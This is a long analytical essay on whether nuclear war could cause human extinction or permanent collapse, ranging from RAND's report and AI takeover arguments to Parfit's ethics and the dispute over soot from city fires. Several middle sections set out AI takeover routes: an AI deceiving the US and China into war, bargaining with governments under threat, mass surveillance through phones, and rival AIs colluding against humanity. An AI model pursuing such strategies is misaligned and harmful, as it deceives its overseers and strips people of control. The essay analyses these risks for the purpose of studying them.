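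This protection lasts only as long as AI depends on people. Vermeer thinks it's plausible that someone will create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. RAND's judgements about AI date from 2025 and may soon be out of date, but its reasons for thinking people would survive the explosions and fallout depend on the number and power of the weapons.

Those reasons also apply only to nuclear war by itself. The Sociable quotes the RAND team's warning that a capable enemy might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. The team also thought that extinction might remain a high risk even if enough people survived to continue the species, because they would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* suggests that an AI that had won control without killing everyone could decide later what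 to do with the survivors.

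## The view that nuclear war would be one stage of an AI takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, answered RAND's report in 2025. Combined with what other writers have said about nuclear weapons, its argument runs:

1. An AI that wants power has to break human resistance, but it doesn't have to kill every human.
2. A nuclear war between states could destroy the governments, armies and industries that would otherwise stop it.
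3. The AI can then decide what to do with the survivors, and it can take its time.

### Control before extinction

The Observatory points out that people who seize a territory by force seldom kill everyone in it. They show their strength and cripple their opponents' ability to fight back. An AI that had done this to the whole world could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND studied.

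One reader objected that this changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only extinction and losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any deadlier. That is true, but the Observatory's argument doesn't depend on their being deadlier.

People who talk about AI "doom" often don't distinguish extinction from civilizational collapse. Axios notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. The AI researcher Yann LeCun told people not to worry much about doom because it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A nuclear war could also be part of an AI takeover, although his comparison treats the two as separate disasters.

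Nuclear winter matters less to this argument than to the claim that a war could kill everyone directly. Even if burning cities put almost no soot into the stratosphere, the war would still wreck capitals, military bases and factories in the countries that fought it.

It is less clear that a nuclear war would leave nobody able to stop an AI. A war between the United States and Russia would leave most of the world's governments standing, at least at first. The two countries might also have about half their warheads left, if the National Academies are right about how much of its arsenal a country would fire. The war would also hurt an AI that still relied on human workers. The argument works only if the war weakens the AI's opponents more than it weakens the AI, which even an enormous death toll would not show.

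### Rotterdam in 1940

The Observatory's main historical example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombs killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that only about 0.01 percent of the population had to die before the rest gave up control.

The bombing did not achieve this by itself. It came on the fifth day of an invasion, when German troops already held much of the country and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Counting the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting raises the share to about 0.04 percent, which is still tiny, so the Observatory's basic point holds.

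But the share of people killed is a poor guide to whether a country will give in. German bombing killed about 43,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941, roughly 0.09 percent of the population, and Britain fought on. The German army had not crossed the Channel, so the British still had a realistic hope of holding out. An AI would need people to believe that resistance was hopeless, and a death toll alone might not convince them.

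Surrender also requires somebody to order it. The Dutch commander told his troops to stop fighting, and most of them obeyed. A nuclear war that destroyed a government could leave nobody with the authority to give such an order, and submarine crews or regional commanders might keep fighting on their own. Rotterdam is therefore a better example of takeover by threat than of takeover by nuclear war. If anything, it suggests that an AI might win without a war on that scale.

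Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI and other catastrophic risks, described a takeover by threat in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI able to kill most people could bargain as a nuclear superpower does, and that some governments might accept its terms rather than face certain destruction. The AI could also offer them technology and play them off against each other. His example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local enemies of the Aztecs did most of the fighting and were later subjugated by the Spanish too.

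Patel asked about the Taliban and the Viet Cong, who outlasted much better-armed American forces. Shulman replied that the American forces could destroy any fixed position but had to respect legal and ethical limits, and could not easily suppress violence between individuals. An AI, he said, might ignore those limits and watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. His answer is reasonable if the phones still work, but many would have no power or network after a nuclear war. The destruction that weakened governments would therefore also make it harder to control the survivors.

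The Dutch example may be too mild in one respect. The occupation ended after five years because Allied armies arrived from abroad. If an AI controlled every country, there would be no outside army to drive it out.

### Nuclear weapons as one cause among several

In a discussion of Ladish's essay, Shulman put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1 percent. His estimate accounts for the chance that no nuclear war happens, so it isn't comparable with Ladish's estimate of below 1 percent, which assumes that a full-scale war has begun.

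He worries more about a war in which the combatants use every weapon they have. A country desperate enough to fire its whole nuclear arsenal might also use biological weapons, and a hostile AI could be one of the combatants. If such a war ended in extinction, nuclear weapons could be a contributing cause, even though they would not have been enough by themselves.

This is a stronger version of the argument that harms compound, because a hostile AI could seek out the people coping best with cold, hunger and radiation, such as those in fishing villages and on remote islands. But the more of the killing the AI has to do itself, the less the nuclear war explains the extinction. The war would matter mainly if it removed defences that would otherwise have saved people, which is hard to judge without knowing how strong the defences and the AI were.

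Shulman also pointed out that arsenals could grow. The United States spent about a tenth of its economic output on its military in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with roughly a thirtieth when he was writing. He estimated that if the United States and China each spent a tenth of their output on their militaries, and half of that on nuclear weapons, each could build more than 20,000 long-range missiles, and the world could have millions of warheads within about a decade. Rapid economic growth driven by AI could increase these numbers further.

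A million 100-kiloton warheads could cause severe blast damage across about 33 million square kilometres, more than a fifth of the world's land. Reassuring calculations based on today's roughly 12,000 warheads would not apply to an arsenal of that size, a point Ladish accepted. But nobody is building on that scale now, and a takeover that happened soon would involve arsenals much closer in size to existing ones.

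In his conversation with Patel, Shulman said the threat of mutual destruction might not restrain an AI as it restrains governments. Developers constantly create and delete copies of AI systems during training, so a system might not care whether any particular copy survived. It might accept a ruinous war if a few copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild.

It is very uncertain whether an AI would have that equipment, because making advanced computer chips requires supply chains that stretch around the world. Shulman called a self-sufficient base that could rebuild all this an "extreme technological demand", and said that it would have to be either very large or built with much better technology than people have now. Until an AI had such a base, it would have a lot to lose from a nuclear war.

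### Herd, Greenblatt and the death toll

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, made the most direct case for nuclear war as a stage of takeover in a 2025 exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, who had written Redwood Research's notes on how many people an AI takeover would kill. Greenblatt guessed that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, leaving aside cases where the AI's later industrial growth kills everyone.

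Herd thought this was much too low because nuclear weapons are already a takeover mechanism "which kills all or most of us". An AI would need only enough robots, power and factories to survive the war and rebuild, and it might gamble on this if it feared that a rival AI would move first. Herd admitted not knowing enough about robotics, or about how nuclear explosions affect electronics, to say how feasible this was. A well-informed person once told Herd that nobody knew whether any humans would survive a nuclear winter, but Herd thought their survival would depend more on whether the winning AI wanted them alive.

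Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear war would probably kill well under half of humanity, and guessed less than 25 percent. He thought the explosions would probably kill fewer than a billion people and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. He had also found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. The Observatory uses the same kind of history to argue that takeover could be easy, which is compatible with Greenblatt's argument that it might not be very deadly.

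The two death tolls would require very different nuclear winters. In a world of eight billion people, Greenblatt's 25 percent is two billion. If the explosions killed close to a billion, famine could kill only about another billion before the total passed his limit. For famine deaths to stay that low, either the fires would have to put much less soot into the stratosphere than the Rutgers-Colorado group expects, which the 2018 Los Alamos simulation suggests they would, or people would have to cope well with a severe winter by sharing their stores, continuing to trade and switching to other foods.

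For most people to die, the war would have to kill more than four billion. If it killed fewer than a billion directly, more than three billion would have to starve. That could happen if the war put a great deal of soot into the stratosphere, trade then broke down, and people had little success in finding other food. Robock estimates that six billion people, three quarters of humanity, might starve.

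Killing "all" of us would take far more than that, and Robock and Toon expect survivors even after a severe nuclear winter. Some leading climate scientists therefore support the "most" in Herd's phrase "all or most" but reject the "all".

Herd soon conceded, saying the higher figure was based on information from around 2017 that was well out of date. OpenAI's chatbot GPT-5 had roughly agreed with Greenblatt. Herd added that advanced AI might produce technology that could prevent much of the starvation, if whoever controlled it chose to help.

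Herd gave up too easily. The Los Alamos study did come out after 2017, but Robock's estimate of six billion deaths is from 2025, so scientists have not simply abandoned the higher estimates. A chatbot's agreement adds little evidence because it was trained on the same disputed literature about nuclear winter. Greenblatt's figure was also a guess rather than a calculation. The exchange changed one person's mind but left the death toll as uncertain as before.

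Greenblatt also pointed out that the nuclear winter would come while AI systems were rapidly becoming more capable, which complicates both estimates. He said it was unclear how this would change the number of deaths. Models of nuclear famine don't include an AI that could help people grow food or stop others from doing so.

### Nuclear war in published takeover stories

Four well-known accounts of AI takeover treat nuclear war very differently. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) is a general sketch of how AI systems could overpower humanity. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* is a story by Clymer, an AI safety researcher, who calls it his "worst nightmare". *AI 2027* is a scenario by a group of forecasters with two endings, one in which an American company races ahead and one in which it slows down. The fourth account is a story in Eliezer Yudkowsky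 and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which SuperSummary retells chapter by chapter.

| Account | Does nuclear war appear? | What it does in the story | What kills people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | No | Nothing | Left open; defeat could mean death, slavery or confinement |
| Clymer | Not between the United States and China, as the AI hopes, but both later strike Russia | Wrecks Russian cities after Russia surrenders to the AI | Mostly engineered diseases, with hunger adding to the toll |
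| *AI 2027*, race ending | No | Nothing, though human nuclear weapons give the AI a reason to wait | A biological attack, then drones |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as retold by SuperSummary | No | Nothing | An engineered virus, then deliberate killing or the side effects of industry |

Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. He argues that if the copies worked together and obtained a safe base, they could grow stronger until humans hesitated to attack them, much as countries now hesitate to attack even some small states. He says he would worry about this even if each copy were no smarter than a person. The AI systems might never need a nuclear war, because people would already have given them the computers,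 money and work that made them strong.

Clymer's story is the only one in which an AI sets out to cause a nuclear war. Its diseases can destroy society, but they can't reach every submarine crew or sheltered pilot, and it fears that the surviving armed forces will bomb its new factories. So it deceives the United States and China into fighting each other first. It hopes that the war will turn nuclear, but officials become suspicious of how the fighting began, and the war stays conventional. The two countries still use up most of their conventional long-range missiles, which gives the AI much of what it wanted and is enough for its plan to work.

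When nuclear weapons do appear, humans use them against the AI in response to a takeover that is already under way. Russia has surrendered to the AI in return for vaccines and disease-resistant crops, and the United States and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities. By then a fifth of the world's people have died of disease, and the toll is rising fast. The strikes destroy much of the cities' infrastructure but don't stop the AI, which keeps building weapons elsewhere while its enemies run out of theirs. Eventually only 3 percent of humanity is left, or about 240 million people.

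In *AI 2027*, the United States and China come close to war but do not fight. Each country's AI warns its own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm rapidly. The two AI systems then arrange a peace deal because they would rather share power than fight. Their jointly designed successor waits until it has a huge robot economy before killing nearly everyone. Earlier in the story, humanity's access to nuclear weapons is one reason for an AI to be patient, since people might still be able to stop it.

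The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, called Sable, also depends on human technology at first. According to SuperSummary, it looks for ways to weaken human control while preserving the infrastructure it needs. A nuclear war would be a poor way to do that. In the story, a pandemic instead kills a tenth of humanity within six months, and robots gradually take over the dead workers' jobs. The rest of humanity dies only much later, when the AI no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would probably kill them on purpose, but they also describe how heat from its industry or the loss of sunlight could kill them.

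None of the four accounts relies on nuclear war to give an AI control. This is only weak evidence about what a real takeover would look like, because the writers chose their plots partly for convenience. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that they picked theirs because it was "plausible and easy to write". The book's *Resources for Part II* adds that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that many other paths lead to the same end. One of those paths could include a nuclear war.

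The stories show how differently the survivors could fare under an AI that nobody can resist. The AI in *AI 2027* hunts them down but stores scans of the victims' brains for possible study or revival. Clymer's AI could also kill everyone once its robots outnumber human workers, but it has "a grain of morality" left, and looking after people takes very little of its resources. It houses them under glass domes with gardens and robot servants, and some learn to enjoy themselves again. They have no say in what the AI does outside and no prospect of ever getting one.

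## The view that collapse without extinction could be just as final

Many philosophers would call humanity's fate in Clymer's story nearly as bad as extinction. Some would say the same of a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuilt, even if no AI were involved.

### Parfit's comparison

The usual starting point is a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, drew between three outcomes:

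- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people
- a nuclear war that kills all of them

Parfit believed the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. He thought most people would see the second difference as the greater one.

He reasoned that a war that kills everyone would also prevent a very long possible future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If the whole of that possible history were a day, he wrote, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

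He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. Those who care little about the sum of happiness and more about science, art and progress towards a just world would mourn the loss of future achievements.

The comparison works only if the surviving 1 percent, about 80 million people today, go on to have the long future that Parfit describes. Suppose their chance of recovery is r, a future without recovery is worth almost nothing, and V is the value of humanity's whole future. Leaving out the deaths in the war itself, which on Parfit's reasoning are few beside all the people still to come, the expected losses are:

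from peace to 99 percent killed: (1 − r) × V

from 99 percent to everyone killed: r × V

If r, the probability of recovery, is 95 percent, killing the last 1 percent of people does 19 times as much damage as killing the first 99 percent, which fits Parfit's ranking. At 50 percent the two losses are equal. At 5 percent the ranking reverses, and the deaths of the first 99 percent account for nearly all the damage. So Parfit's ranking holds only if recovery is more likely than not, and his "very much greater" requires a probability well above 50 percent.

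A future without recovery would still be worth something. If a population of 10 million foragers lasted as long as a civilization of eight billion would have, there would be about one life for every 800 the civilization would have had. A utilitarian would count those lives. Someone who cared mainly about science would see an almost total loss, though foragers can make art and treat one another fairly.

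### Collapse as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2013 paper lists permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, and includes "unrecovered collapse" as one form of it. If extinction is so bad because it destroys the future, a permanent collapse is bad for the same reason.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These futures could have no humans, no civilization, or an intact civilization with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave the example of a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people have to live as foragers forever.

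Even if people survived a nuclear war, the loss could become permanent in four ways. Survivors might never rebuild industry, or they might rebuild it with worse values or institutions. A later disaster might kill them while they were still weakened, or an AI that outlasted the war might prevent recovery.

### Industry never returns

Ord himself thinks nuclear winter is unlikely to cause a permanent collapse. In a passage quoted in *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, he points to New Zealand, as Robock and Toon do, and to south-east Australia. He finds it hard to see why these places wouldn't keep most of their technology and institutions.

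Researchers writing for PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, question the assumption that survivors would rebuild civilization. *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor* finds that some islands could probably feed their people through a nuclear winter but might still lose their industry if trade collapsed.

These are good objections to the claim that New Zealand would come through intact, but they don't show that industry would be gone for good. Even if the survivors' descendants had only a 1 percent chance of rebuilding industry in any given century, their chance of failing for 100,000 years (1,000 centuries) would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

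For the loss to be permanent, something would have to keep the chance of recovery close to zero century after century. A ruined environment might do this, as might a shortage of coal and oil that people could reach without modern machinery. A later section examines the evidence on rebuilding and whether either is likely. Researchers have studied the question less than one might expect. Luisa Rodriguez, for instance, investigated whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, but left out the chance that technology would stagnate indefinitely.

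### Industry returns with worse values

The philosopher William MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a nuclear war's most important long-term effect could plausibly be on the values of the civilization that came back, more than on the chance of extinction. Ord calls the worst case "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime rules everyone and nobody can ever get free.

A permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on what follows a collapse, measures disasters in "units of extinction" and allows some to score above one. Greaves points out that even people who don't think extinction would be enormously bad would probably consider a permanent tyranny a catastrophe.

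The harm from a bad start might not be permanent. Regimes fall and moral ideas change, so it might fade over a few thousand years. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, responds to the more general objection that the effects of almost everything people do now will eventually "wash out". Forethought's summary of the argument, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, describes technologies that might prevent this. People might live forever, or pass on their values perfectly to the next generation. They might also be able to alter their own minds, so that a religious zealot could choose never to doubt.

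Survivors of a deep collapse would have none of these technologies. A cruel regime that arose among them would have to last for generations before it could make itself permanent, and most regimes don't last that long. The danger is greater after a less destructive war that ruins some great powers but leaves another able to build advanced AI within a few years, because that power's rulers could make their values permanent before their regime had time to change.

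### A later disaster kills the survivors

RAND worried that the survivors of one catastrophe would be far more vulnerable to the next. How much this adds to the danger depends on the kind of disaster and how long the survivors stay vulnerable.

Natural disasters big enough to kill everyone are very rare. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once every 66 million years, the chance of one is about 1 in 660,000 in any century and only 1.5 percent over a million years. Humans survived natural hazards for some 200,000 years, nearly all of them without industry. Natural disasters would become a serious threat only if humanity failed to rebuild for an extremely long time, and by then it would already have lost most of its future to that failure.

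Human-made disasters could come much sooner. The war might release engineered diseases while hospitals and laboratories were in ruins. Later, rebuilding would bring back the means of self-destruction. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilization could cause its own collapse. It criticizes how little research asks whether a recovered civilization would do well.

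Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 90 percent chance of recovering from any collapse, and that each recovered civilization has an even chance of collapsing again before it gets past the danger. If x is the chance that the survivors' descendants eventually get through, then

x = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5x)

which makes x about 82 percent. The repeated danger lowers the chance of a good outcome from 90 percent to 82, which is less than one might fear, because most collapses allow another attempt. The result would be worse if each collapse used up resources that the next civilization needed. The essay's author says in a discussion of it that a sensible model of all this would be extremely hard to build, and that an earlier attempt was too simple.

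### An AI prevents recovery

The other possibility is that an AI comes out of the war in control and never gives it up. It might keep people poor and scattered, or it might rebuild industry faster than humans could and run it for its own purposes, with people having no say in how it was used.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves Homo sapiens "as we have done with giant pandas". This is an existential catastrophe even though the species survives.

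Here the permanent loss comes from the takeover, so it doesn't depend on how severe the nuclear winter is. Suppose an AI rules the world for a billion years after the war. It might begin with seven billion human subjects if the fires produced little soot, or two billion after a severe nuclear winter. The difference is five billion lives, but humanity loses its future in both cases. It would also lose its future if the AI took over without a war. Showing that nuclear winter is a myth would therefore weaken the case for the other three kinds of permanent loss but barely affect this one.

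The severity of the nuclear winter still matters if it affects who wins. If the AI still depended on people and the war disabled it too, the survivors would face only the ordinary difficulties of rebuilding.

Vasco Grilo, who has written about nuclear risk as a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, argues that AI could be more final than nuclear war even if both caused extinction. If a war killed everyone, another species might in time evolve human-like abilities, but an AI in control could stop any successor from taking over. To estimate how long a new species would take to evolve, he assumes about the 66 million years between the dinosaurs' extinction and today, then doubles the figure to allow for further mass extinctions. He notes that the Earth has about a billion habitable years left. On these assumptions, the chance that no such species appears after a war is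 about 0.05 percent.

The contrast is sound, but the figure isn't very reliable because it rests on one precedent. Any creature able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere.

Whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe also depends on what the AI does with its power. Greaves observes that it might not be one if the AI replaced humanity but then created many beings with good lives. This follows from counting the value of the whole future without giving special weight to humans.

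### Daniel's objection to Ladish

In 2020, Ladish argued in an essay that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. Max Daniel, another researcher interested in humanity's long-term future, agreed but thought the essay was dangerously incomplete. It considered only whether a war would kill everyone fairly directly, either at once or by starvation within about 20 years. Daniel thought the greatest existential threat from nuclear war might be a collapse that changed the course of civilization for the worse, whereas Ladish had concluded that it was the effect on the climate.

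For example, people might permanently lose modern technology and with it the ability to deflect an asteroid. Daniel considered this fairly unlikely. But someone could accept all of Ladish's evidence and still think that nuclear war was a major existential risk. Daniel wrote that one kind of risk was very small, but that nobody had a good idea how large the total was. Daniel feared that readers would conclude that nuclear war hardly mattered in the long run.

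Ladish accepted this description of what people knew and said the essay was meant to correct a common belief that nuclear war would kill everyone. He expected survivors to keep the most important basic technologies and regain the others relatively quickly. Daniel's best guess was similarly that most plausible kinds of collapse would not be existential catastrophes, but with much less confidence than in the claim about direct extinction.

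Calculations of blast areas and radiation doses can show that people would survive, but they are almost no help in predicting what kind of society the survivors would build.

### Shulman and Grilo on indirect risk

In an essay, Grilo put the chance of extinction from nuclear war extremely low and guessed that this was a good measure of how much nuclear war mattered for the long-term future. Shulman also thought direct extinction very unlikely, but in a 2024 reply he set out the indirect danger and wrote that the question of extinction "misses most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons".

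Shulman argued that a nuclear war could wreck international cooperation. He also thought that liberal democracy owes a good deal to historical luck, which might not recur, and that a state with a secret biological arsenal might release all of it during an all-out war, just as the war disrupted defences against disease. His main example was a war between Russia and NATO that destroyed most of the NATO economies and their supplies of computer chips, leaving China to dominate the world while powerful AI was on its way. He thought this would make a big difference to the chance of permanent totalitarian rule, in which one dictator's values overrode everyone else's. This scenario would not require a severe nuclear winter, and he considered the more extreme predictions of nuclear winter plausibly exaggerated.

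Ord takes a similar view of war between great powers, including wars that stay conventional. He told Fitch that ruling out such wars would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century.

Grilo agreed that these considerations were relevant but doubted that they mattered much. His essay had criticized a "regression to the inscrutable", in which people begin with risks they can estimate, such as famine, and when those turn out to be small, move on to risks that nobody can estimate. He asked for evidence that a war would make the release of biological weapons much likelier. He also said there was little research on how likely permanent lock-in was, or on how much it would matter whether a democracy or an autocracy developed powerful AI. Shulman had co-written a paper on lock-in, but it mostly addressed whether lock-in was feasible. Grilo said he would not be surprised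 if the chance of a nuclear war causing AI-enabled lock-in this century was below 1 in 100 million.

A chance of lock-in below 1 in 100 million is very low for something so little studied. Grilo's essay used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack before 2050 and an 11 percent chance that, if a deadly one happened, more than 1,000 weapons would explode. Together they imply roughly a 3 percent chance of a very large nuclear war by mid-century. For the chance of lock-in to stay below 1 in 100 million, fewer than one in three million such wars could lead to it. Weak evidence that these wars could cause lock-in doesn't justify that much confidence that they wouldn't.

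Shulman agreed that academic journals had published little on AI developed by dictatorships, but said he did not consider lock-in a remote possibility if the Chinese Communist Party led the development of advanced AI. Neither of them calculated how much a nuclear war would change the odds.

In 2022, David Denkenberger and colleagues published two models of how a full-scale nuclear war would affect the long-term future. The war reduces the future's value by 24 percent in one model and 7 percent in the other. Grilo thinks both figures are too high, and even 24 percent is well below the 50 percent that Greaves would accept as the threshold for an existential catastrophe. But a 7 percent loss would still be enormous, and Forethought asks why people who worry about the long-term future should concentrate only on the drastic losses.

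## How much soot city fires would put into the stratosphere

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the first thing that determines how many people would starve after a nuclear war and how hard it would be for survivors to rebuild. Most of the published debate is about one hypothetical war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs over the other's most crowded districts. Each bomb has a yield of 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. This war is small compared with those in AI takeover scenarios, but the Rutgers-Colorado and Los Alamos groups have both studied it in detail, and their soot estimates differ widely.

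### Where 5 teragrams comes from

The best-known estimate for this war, 5 Tg of soot, comes from *Consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (Toon et al., 2007). The paper gives values for the five terms of the soot formula: burned area, fuel load, share of the fuel that burns, soot per tonne of fuel burned, and share of the soot that escapes rain and reaches the stratosphere.

The estimate assumes that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned in Hiroshima, so 50 bombs would burn 650 square kilometres.

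The fuel load is harder to estimate. They could find no detailed study of the burnable material in a megacity in a developing country, so they based their estimate on the number of residents. They divided an estimate of all the wood, petroleum products, plastic and asphalt roofing in the developed world around 1980 by its population, which gave 11 tonnes per person. At that rate, the Indian targets hold an average of 350 kilograms of fuel per square metre of ground, and the Pakistani targets 280.

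They then assumed that all of it burns, that each kilogram gives off about 20 grams of soot, and that 80 percent of the soot escapes the "black rain" that falls from the fire's own clouds. For 50 bombs on each country:

India: 650 km² × 350 kg/m² × 1 × 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 3.6 Tg

Pakistan: 650 km² × 280 kg/m² × 1 × 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 2.9 Tg

The total is about 6.5 Tg, but people in Indian and Pakistani cities own less flammable material than people in rich countries do. Toon et al. compared car ownership, household rubbish and carbon emissions, and concluded that fuel per person was perhaps half the rich-country level, which would reduce the total to about 3.3 Tg. They did not apply this reduction to their figures for individual countries, and gave a range of 1 to 5 Tg for the war. Robock and colleagues used the top of that range, 5 Tg, in their main climate simulation in 2007, and later studies kept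 that figure.

The 5 Tg figure is a round number between the totals with and without the discount. It is a high estimate, because Toon et al. describe both complete burning and the 80 percent escape rate as upper limits.

The last term in the formula also covers two steps. Soot that escapes the rain reaches only the upper part of the weather layer, and self-lofting has to carry it from there into the stratosphere. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014), the best-known later simulation of this war, started the soot at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres. Over India and Pakistan, the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 kilometres. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), a comparison of the two groups' work by a retired atmospheric scientist, reports that 60 to 70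 percent of the soot in that simulation reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

Even a small amount of soot matters because self-lofting keeps it in the atmosphere much longer. Smoke in the lower atmosphere lasts about a week, but Robock and colleagues found that the lofted soot took six years to fall to 37 percent of its starting amount. They think 1980s climate models did not show this long lifetime because the models did not extend high enough to simulate the smoke's rise.

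### The Los Alamos simulation

The Rutgers-Colorado method assumes a firestorm and estimates how much soot it would make. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) simulates the fire itself, including the fireball, what its flash ignites, how the flames spread and how the smoke rises. As Hess explains, Los Alamos is a nuclear weapons laboratory and its scientists were reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target, so they simulated a fire in a generic suburb of Atlanta, for which they had good data. They then placed the smoke over India and Pakistan in a climate model.

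A hundred of these fires made 3.7 Tg of soot, which is close to the Rutgers-Colorado group's 5 Tg only by coincidence. Reisner's group did not model soot chemistry, so they assumed as a worst case that all the fuel that burned turned into soot, which is 50 times the Rutgers-Colorado rate. Their 3.7 Tg of soot therefore came from only 3.7 Tg of fuel, or 37,000 tonnes per bomb. The Rutgers-Colorado group's 5 Tg requires burning about 3.1 million tonnes per bomb.

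| | Rutgers-Colorado | Los Alamos, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel load | 280 to 350 kg/m² before any discount | About 10 kg/m² |
| Fuel burned per bomb | About 3.1 million tonnes | About 37,000 tonnes |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 20 grams | 1,000 grams |
| Soot from 100 bombs | 5 Tg after black rain | 3.7 Tg |
| Starting height of the soot | Assumed: 9 to 13.5 km | Simulated: nearly all below 12 km |

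The two groups' estimates of how much burns therefore differ by a factor of about 85. If the fires in the Los Alamos model had produced soot at the Rutgers-Colorado rate, they would have produced a total of about 0.07 Tg.

The height of the soot widens the gap further. Most of the soot in the Los Alamos simulations stayed below 9 kilometres, and rain removed 78 percent of that within two months. Reisner and colleagues found that the remaining soot had a detectable effect on global temperature only in the first five years, mostly in the far north, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter.

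### The same soot gives the same cooling

Reisner's climate model produced results similar to those of earlier studies when it was run with the other side's figure of 5 Tg of soot, at heights of 9 to 13 kilometres. Hess reports that the soot took 8.4 years to fall to 37 percent of its starting amount, compared with 8.7 years in the earlier study by Mills and colleagues.

This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups used the same climate model, the Community Earth System Model. But Robock and colleagues had used a different model, from NASA, and found that 5 Tg would cool the world by an average of 1.25 degrees Celsius for several years, and that half a degree of cooling would remain after a decade. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists the Los Alamos run among several published simulations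 of the same amount of soot.

### Robock's objections and Reisner's replies

In 2019 Robock, Toon and a colleague published a critique of the Los Alamos study. Their main complaint was that Reisner's simulated fire never became a firestorm. They also said the simulated wind was too strong, the model left out the heat that clouds release, and the simulation ended too soon. Reisner and colleagues answered each point in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) and conceded some.

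By a common rule of thumb, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area larger than 1.3 square kilometres. The Atlanta suburb had about a quarter of the necessary fuel. Robock's group calculated that it had less than a tenth as much fuel as any of the hundred Indian and Pakistani targets.

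Reisner's group simulated the fire again with more fuel. The amount of soot roughly doubled with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, but rose only about sixfold with 720 kilograms, which is near the top of the range Toon had calculated for South Asian targets. The fire used up oxygen faster than fresh air could reach it, so most of the extra fuel did not burn in the time simulated.

A higher fuel load alone would not produce the estimated 5 Tg of soot. Six times 3.7 Tg is about 22 Tg, but that assumes all the burned fuel becomes soot. At the Rutgers-Colorado rate of soot production, the total is roughly 0.4 Tg.

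Reisner's group agreed that the fire in their original simulation was not a firestorm. They argued that a firestorm is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities anyway, because most of the buildings are concrete. Concrete does not burn, and when the blast knocks it down, the rubble smothers whatever is underneath.

The reply about wind was that the surface wind in the simulation was 2.4 metres per second, which is below the limit for a firestorm.

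**Heat from clouds.** When a plume of smoke rises, the water vapour in it condenses into cloud and releases latent heat, which pushes the plume higher. The Los Alamos model used dry, stable air, so it didn't include this heating. Reisner's group agreed that it needed more research, but pointed out that the same clouds also produce rain, which might wash out more than the 20 percent of soot that the Rutgers-Colorado group allows for.

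The simulated fire lasted 40 minutes. Reisner's group defended this length by arguing that thin fuels such as paper, which burn first and fastest, send up most of the soot that can get high enough to matter. Furniture and other thick fuels burn or smoulder for longer but send less soot into the upper atmosphere.

The historical firestorms fit this reply badly, because a 40-minute simulation of Hiroshima or Hamburg would have ended before the firestorm peaked. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at 8:15 a.m. According to Toon et al., the fires there took about half an hour to become widespread and burned most violently from about 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. At Hamburg in 1943, the fire was at its worst two to three hours after the bombing.

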